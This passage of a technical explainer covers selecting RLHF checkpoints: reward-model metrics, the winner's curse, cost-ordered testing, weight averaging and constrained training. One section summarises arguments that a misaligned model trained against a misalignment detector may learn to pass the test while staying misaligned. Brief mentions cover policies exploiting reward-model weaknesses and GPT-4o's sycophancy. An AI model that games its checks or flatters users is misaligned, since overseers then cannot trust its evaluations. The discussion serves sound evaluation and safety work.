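| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the bottom four policies were no better than the starting model. The gap between the best and worst policies implies that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

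The best predictor of the final Arena scores was accuracy, meaning how often a reward model agreed with a person's vote on a single pair of answers. Its correlation with those scores was 0.77. Metrics based on checkable answers were weaker predictors overall, though mathematics was the most useful of those domains. Metrics that compared the reward model's ranking of the 20 models with people's ranking had almost no correlation with the Arena scores.

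The last result makes sense given what training requires. A reward model that recognizes the style of the strongest models and always scores it highly will rank the 20 models well, but it won't help choose between two answers from the same policy, which is all DPO used it for here. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) likewise argues that aggregate measures can be right for ranking whole models but don't show that a judge can choose between answers to one prompt. Choosing a checkpoint means ranking whole models, so a team should test a judge used for checkpoint selection on whether it ranks checkpoints as people do. If a reward model will be used for training, the team should test it on single pairs of answers.

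Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average. They put the category scores on a common scale and summarized them by the lowest score, the highest and points in between. Lower summaries predicted better for nearly every metric, and for accuracy the correlation reached 0.80. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. That explanation doesn't apply directly here, because nothing trains against the chosen checkpoint, but users will still run into its weaknesses. In the four-checkpoint example, ranking checkpoints by their lowest rescaled score selects B, whose lowest score is 0.78, compared with 0.44 for C and 0.11 for A.

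RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the outcome. Nemotron's reward model had the highest score in Wang's RewardBench comparison, 89.3 points, but produced the lowest-scoring policy. But most of the nine reward models came from the top of RewardBench, and a benchmark that separates good reward models from bad ones may be useless for ranking the good ones.

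With only nine policies, an observed correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values up to about 0.66. The team compared many metrics, so the best one probably benefited partly from luck. They used one starting model and DPO, and they warn that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO. They measured outcomes only by human preference, so the study doesn't show which metrics predict accuracy or safety.

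*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with a different outcome. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, safety and mathematics. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four. The overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores.

The team used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on a range of public tests. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87, and factuality was the most predictive domain. Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of PPO training. The team trained policies with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

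Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced poor policies when they came from a different model line than the policy, or when they had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Neither study compared checkpoints from a single run, where differences are usually smaller. Both suggest that easy-to-run measures are better at rejecting bad candidates than at ranking good ones, which is a reason to use them early and make the final choice with a more direct test.

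### Testing in order of cost

A threshold rule excludes the same checkpoints whatever order the tests come in, so the order affects only the cost. That isn't true of rules such as "keep the five with the highest reward," because the top five depend on which checkpoints are still there. A sensible sequence is:

| Test | Checkpoints tested | Reason to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Software counts of loops and cut-off responses | All | Clearly more loops than the starting model |
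| A second reward model and length-controlled reward | Those that remain | Clearly behind the best |
| Automatic fact-checking and safety tests | Those that remain | Failure of a set limit |
| People checking flagged responses and a sample of claims | A short list | Serious faults that software missed or misjudged |
| Direct human comparison and expert reading | Two or three finalists | Fewer wins, or a serious fault |

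It is usually best to run the cheapest test first, but the order should also depend on the share of checkpoints each test excludes. Suppose one test costs $10 per checkpoint and excludes 10 percent of them, while another costs $50 and excludes 80 percent. Starting with the cheap test costs an average of $10 + 0.9 × $50, or $55 per checkpoint. Starting with the expensive one costs $50 + 0.2 × $10, or $52. If the tests exclude checkpoints independently of each other, running them in increasing order of cost divided by share excluded minimizes the average cost.

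Early tests should be lenient, and the 98 percent bound in Matrenok's rule is a good example to follow. Leniency adds a few checkpoints to the next test, but it reduces the risk that a noisy score eliminates the best checkpoint before a more reliable test.

Human comparison comes last because the number of judgments needed grows so quickly with the number of candidates. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. At 780 comparisons per pair, enough to detect a true win rate of 55 percent, comparing them all would take about 148,000 judgments. Comparing three finalists would take 2,340. Meta similarly saved effort by using reward-model scores to shortlist versions of Llama 2-Chat.

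Someone also needs to read the finalist checkpoints' outputs and look for faults that none of the tests cover. Weights and limits can't account for a fault that nobody measures, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

In the four-checkpoint example, the limits would exclude C and D before anyone compared their answers. If the true win rates of A and B against the same opponent are 55 and 61 percent, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer B to A about 56 percent of the time. Confirming that would take about 520 comparisons, not counting ties. If people like the two equally, the team should keep A, which is less repetitive, more accurate and safer.

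## Chance, overuse and the reliability of the choice

A team can choose the right measures, combine them sensibly and still pick a checkpoint that scored well mostly by chance. The top score also tends to overstate the quality of the checkpoint that earned it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

### How much luck adds to the top score

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

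Now take ten checkpoints that would each answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly, and test them on 500. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the top score would therefore be about 3 points too high, so the team would see roughly 73 percent. With 100 equally good checkpoints, the overestimate would be about 5 points.

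If the checkpoints are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest score does no harm, although the team will expect too much of it. If they differ, luck can put a worse checkpoint first. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations, because an option with a large real lead can rank first without luck.

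### Shared questions and larger tests

The 3-point figure assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent, as if each had answered its own 500 questions. When all the checkpoints answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. The noise that affects the choice comes from questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. If each pair of checkpoints differs on a share q of the n questions, this noise has a standard deviation of √(q/2n) per checkpoint. With q at 10 percent and 500 questions, that is 1 point, and the expected overestimate falls to about 1.5 points.

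Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance inflates the winner's score on SWE-bench Verified, a public ranking of 173 models on the same 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models on each draw, and measured how far each draw's winner scored above its result on the full set. After rescaling to 500 tasks, they put the overestimate at 0.9 points, which lowers the two leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. Thirteen models were too close to separate reliably. A team could apply the same procedure to its checkpoints without running new evaluations, then treat the leading group as tied.

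Testing two checkpoints, such as the top scorer and the last one, on the same questions cuts the standard error of the difference between their scores from about 2.9 points to 1.4. But an ordinary significance test assumes that the team chose the pair in advance. If the team picked one of them because it scored highest, the test will produce too many false positives.

More questions improve the choice itself. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, with q still at 10 percent. A formula that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt from animal breeding gives the expected lead of the top scorer over the average checkpoint:

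| Questions | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |

Choosing with a perfect test would give a real lead of about 1.5 points. The smallest test shows the largest apparent lead but results in the worst choice.

### Repeated runs and fresh tests

Evaluators can also sample several answers to each question, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of questions. If the two sources contribute equally to the 2-point standard error, sampling eight answers per question reduces it only to about 1.5 points.

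Repeating the training with a new seed shows whether the same step is best across runs. If step 600 appears best in one run and step 300 in the next, the team has little reason to always choose step 600, though each checkpoint may still be the best in its own run.

A fresh test removes the winner's curse from the reported score, as long as the team doesn't use the result to choose again. The fresh score still has ordinary sampling error, and it doesn't correct a poor choice.

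When prompts are scarce, a team can reuse them by splitting them repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a candidate on one part of an evaluation pool, scores the choice on the other part, and averages the results over many splits. This estimates how well the selection rule works, which can differ from the quality of any one winner. The paper's main version also gives every candidate some weight. At the setting used, a candidate scoring 73 percent gets only about 3 percent more weight than one scoring 70, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average. A team that will keep only the top checkpoint needs a rule that gives the highest scorer much more weight.

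Fresh data can't correct a flawed measure, such as a reward model that scores long answers too highly. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a predictive model is accurate overall but recommends a treatment with no benefit, because it is wrong where data are sparse. Using separate data for fitting and evaluation doesn't fix the problem.

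### Choosing by the hardest training questions

A selection set costs computation, because every checkpoint has to answer every prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to choose from the training logs alone. They reasoned that success on questions the model is unsure about is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones. Their method works as follows:

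1. For each checkpoint, collect the questions from the previous 100 training steps. In their experiments, each step used 8 questions with 8 answers each.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty about each answer by its average negative log-likelihood, and average this over the answers to each question.
3. Keep the most uncertain few percent of the questions.
4. Average the training reward on those questions.
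5. Choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

The uncertainty measure for an answer a of T tokens to a question s is

ANLL(a) = −(1/T) Σ log p(a_t | s, earlier tokens)

If the model gives every token a probability of 90 percent, the result is about 0.11. At 50 percent, it is about 0.69. Dividing by T keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they contain more tokens.

The team used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds for each pairing of model and training set. Each run had 1,000 steps and ten saved checkpoints. The team tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations of model and benchmark for each training set. They compared the new method with alternatives that included taking the last checkpoint and choosing by training reward or held-out reward.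 The new method was best, or tied for best, in 6 of the 12 combinations after training on GSM8K, 9 after DeepScaleR and 5 after GSM-Symbolic.

Averaged over all 36 combinations, its checkpoints scored 19.9 percent, compared with 18.7 for the last checkpoint and 18.5 for the one with the highest held-out reward. About 60 percent of its lead over the last checkpoint came from AMC 2023, a high-school competition with at most 50 problems, where one more correct answer adds at least 2 points. Many of the gains were smaller than the spread between seeds:

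| Model and training set | Benchmark | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR | AMC 2023 | 55.0 ± 2.1 | 54.2 ± 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | AMC 2023 | 7.5 ± 6.1 | 6.7 ± 2.9 |
| Falcon3-1B, GSM-Symbolic | AMC 2023 | 6.7 ± 5.1 | 5.8 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR | OlympiadBench | 28.7 ± 0.7 | 26.9 ± 2.3 |
| Falcon3-1B, GSM8K | MATH-500 | 20.2 ± 0.6 | 18.5 ± 0.9 |

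The last row looks clearer, but the team had used MATH-500 to decide what percentage of questions to keep, so the MATH-500 results aren't an independent test of the method.

The scores are also based on very few questions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on GSM8K, the method kept 24 of 800 questions, or 3 percent. Different checkpoints were mostly judged on different questions, so one could score highest because its hard questions happened to be easier than the others'. Park and colleagues avoided this by grading every checkpoint of a model on the same questions. When Nguyen's team cut the window to 10 steps, leaving two or three questions per checkpoint, most benchmark results changed little. They take this as evidence that a short window is enough, but it may instead mean that the choice of checkpoint hardly affected those results.

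Software can check the final answer to a math problem, but a learned reward model may be inaccurate on the same questions that the policy is uncertain about. The method could then favor the checkpoint that best earns undeserved reward on difficult prompts. It saves computation, but a team using it for RLHF would still need to check the reward independently.

### How much selection recovers

Checkpoints can differ noticeably even when a team would gain little by choosing between them. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 completed training runs. The median gap between the highest and lowest checkpoint accuracy within a run was 3.5 points. Part of such a gap is due to chance, since ten equally good checkpoints that differ on 10 percent of 500 shared questions would show a gap of about 3 points.

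Chang's team tested three selection rules on 60 mathematics runs, using just over 300 validation examples, and then measured accuracy on separate questions. The first rule was to choose the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers, and the second was to choose the one with the lowest validation loss. The third, which did not require knowing the correct answers, was to find the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints and choose the checkpoint whose answers matched these most often.

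| Selection rule | Gain over lowest loss (points) | Gain over last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Most agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The first two rules beat validation loss, but the team couldn't show that either beat keeping the last checkpoint. Going from 32 examples to the full set improved the most-correct-answers rule by only 0.32 points. Results on 12 new runs with commonsense questions were similar. With 1,024 validation questions, the most-correct-answers rule gained 0.09 points over the last checkpoint, and the interval again included zero.

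The team also measured how much reusing the selection questions for evaluation would exaggerate the gain. They chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

The warning about reused questions and the advice to compare any selection rule with keeping the last checkpoint also apply to RLHF. The finding that the last checkpoint is hard to beat may not carry over. In RLHF, quality can fall steadily after its peak, as it did in the preference-training runs that peaked a quarter of the way through, so choosing an earlier checkpoint can recover much more. Chang's team also selected by the same kind of accuracy they wanted to improve, whereas an RLHF team often has to select by an imperfect substitute.

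### Should a trusted measure go into the reward?

A team that trusts a measure enough to choose checkpoints by it should arguably train on it. Training on the measure can create a good checkpoint, whereas selection can only find one that training has produced. Sparrow's rule reward reduced rule violations, and fine-grained RLHF reduced factual errors. A team that leaves such a measure out of the reward may have to choose among checkpoints that all have the same avoidable fault.

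The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for keeping some measures out of training. In its example, a developer's training methods produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend) only 10 percent of the time. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

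If the developer adds the test to the reward, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass it, training will probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Almost every model then passes, so passing is weaker evidence of alignment than before, and the chance that a passing model is aligned returns to about 10 percent.

A response on the same site, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a measure can also make good models more common. Bayes' rule covers both effects:

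odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

If 10 percent of models are aligned, and 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass a test they weren't trained on, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1, or 1 to 1. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio of pass rates is 1, and the test provides no evidence. Training on the test could still be worthwhile if it raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, which is better than the 50 percent from selection. If it raises the share only to 30 percent, selection is better.

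Keeping the test out of training can also be expensive. In the example, only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer needs five to six full training runs on average to get one that does. The runs may not be independent, because they share data, methods and people, and in that case each failure is a reason to expect more.

Checkpoints from a single run are even less independent. If the model learned a bad behavior early in the run, all ten may have it, in which case testing more of them won't find a good one.

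Whether to train on a measure or reserve it for selecting checkpoints depends largely on how easily a policy can satisfy it without improving. Software tests that cover everything a program should do are good candidates for the reward, while a judge that accepts confident, invented citations is a poor one. A team can often do some of both, for example by training with one fact-checker and selecting checkpoints with another that uses different sources and prompts.

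### Selection is also optimization

Choosing checkpoints by a measure exploits the measure's errors, as training on it does, but a single choice from a short list does so only weakly. If 1 percent of candidates have a fault that the measure rewards, a list of ten has at most a 10 percent chance of including one, so the chance of choosing one is no higher. With 1,000 candidates, the same calculation gives no useful limit. Training on the measure can be worse than choosing from either list because it can move the policy toward the fault.

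KL distance gives another way to compare the pressure. Coste and colleagues use this formula for choosing the best of n independent samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is about 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The formula describes responses and applies to checkpoints only by analogy, because neighboring checkpoints are far from independent. The analogy does show how repeated choices add up. Three rounds of choosing one of ten can exert roughly as much pressure as one choice from 1,000, if each round starts from the previous winner and produces new variations.

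Hu and Tang studied such a process in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposed four new versions of an instruction, scored them on the same small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. With 16 questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

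These loops changed instructions rather than weights, so the numbers don't predict the error in an RLHF project. But RLHF teams also reuse tests, for example when they try different KL penalties, compare seeds or choose the policy that will supply responses for the next reward model. A team that keeps changing its training data and retraining until a poor safety score improves is also indirectly optimizing that score, even though it isn't part of the reward.

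Repeated selection can make a model worse while every recorded step looks like progress. If a change lowers true accuracy by 2 points and is tested with a standard error of 2 points, it will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time, and the measured gain in those cases will average about 1 point. A team that tries many such changes will eventually accept some. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, loops that started from an already good instruction and used 16 selection questions showed a gain of 12.5 points, while accuracy on separate questions fell by 2.2 points.

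They also scored the starting and final versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to detect a small improvement. The extra scoring also corrects only the reported gain and doesn't improve the choice of version. When the loops instead used half of their selection questions to confirm each change, the final results were slightly worse on average than with the simple rule, though the difference could be due to chance.

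Teams should keep a record of every candidate they have scored, including those from abandoned runs, because counting only the last run's checkpoints understates how much selection has taken place. They should also reserve some prompts and human judgments for a final check. If the results lead them to train the model further, they need new prompts and judgments for the next check.

### Alternatives to picking one checkpoint

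Teams can avoid relying on a single lucky checkpoint by averaging the weights of several. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. If the checkpoints fluctuate around a good solution, averaging can cancel some of the fluctuation. It won't remove a tendency they all share, such as writing needlessly long answers.

The average model can also behave differently from every checkpoint that went into it. For example, if a model's output is the product of its two weights, weights of 1 and 1 give 1, and so do −1 and −1, but averaging the two pairs gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Averaging is usually more promising for neighboring checkpoints because they are more alike. The team still has to choose which checkpoints to include, because averaging across the peak can mix good policies with overoptimized ones. It should then test the average as a new candidate, alongside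 the last checkpoint and the best single one.

Reward model ensembles address the problem earlier by reducing the reward for responses on which the models disagree. Coste's team mislabeled 25 percent of their training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. With these noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, maximizing the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization, but more cautious ways of combining the scores prevented it.

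For the main PPO comparison in that study, the researchers still had to choose each method's KL penalty, and they did so by final performance under a gold reward model that an ordinary project wouldn't have. A team using an ensemble still has to choose the penalty, the degree of caution and the stopping point. It also needs outside measures for errors that come from the shared comparisons.

Other methods change the training objective. Multi-objective training combines several rewards, as Sparrow and fine-grained RLHF did. Constrained training maximizes one reward while keeping another quantity, such as the average rate of rule violations, below a limit. A common form maximizes

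r − λ(c − C)

where r is the reward, c is the estimated violation rate, C is the limit and λ is a penalty that rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they don't. Compared with choosing among finished checkpoints, this has the advantage of steering the policy toward acceptable behavior throughout the run.

A limit on the training average doesn't guarantee that every saved checkpoint meets it. As λ adjusts, the policy can alternate between meeting and breaking the limit, so the last checkpoint may break it. The estimate c usually comes from a learned model with errors that the policy can exploit. Selection therefore has to include a check of the limit on new prompts, with a measure that training didn't use. In multi-objective training, each set of weights produces a different policy, so someone still has to decide which balance to keep.
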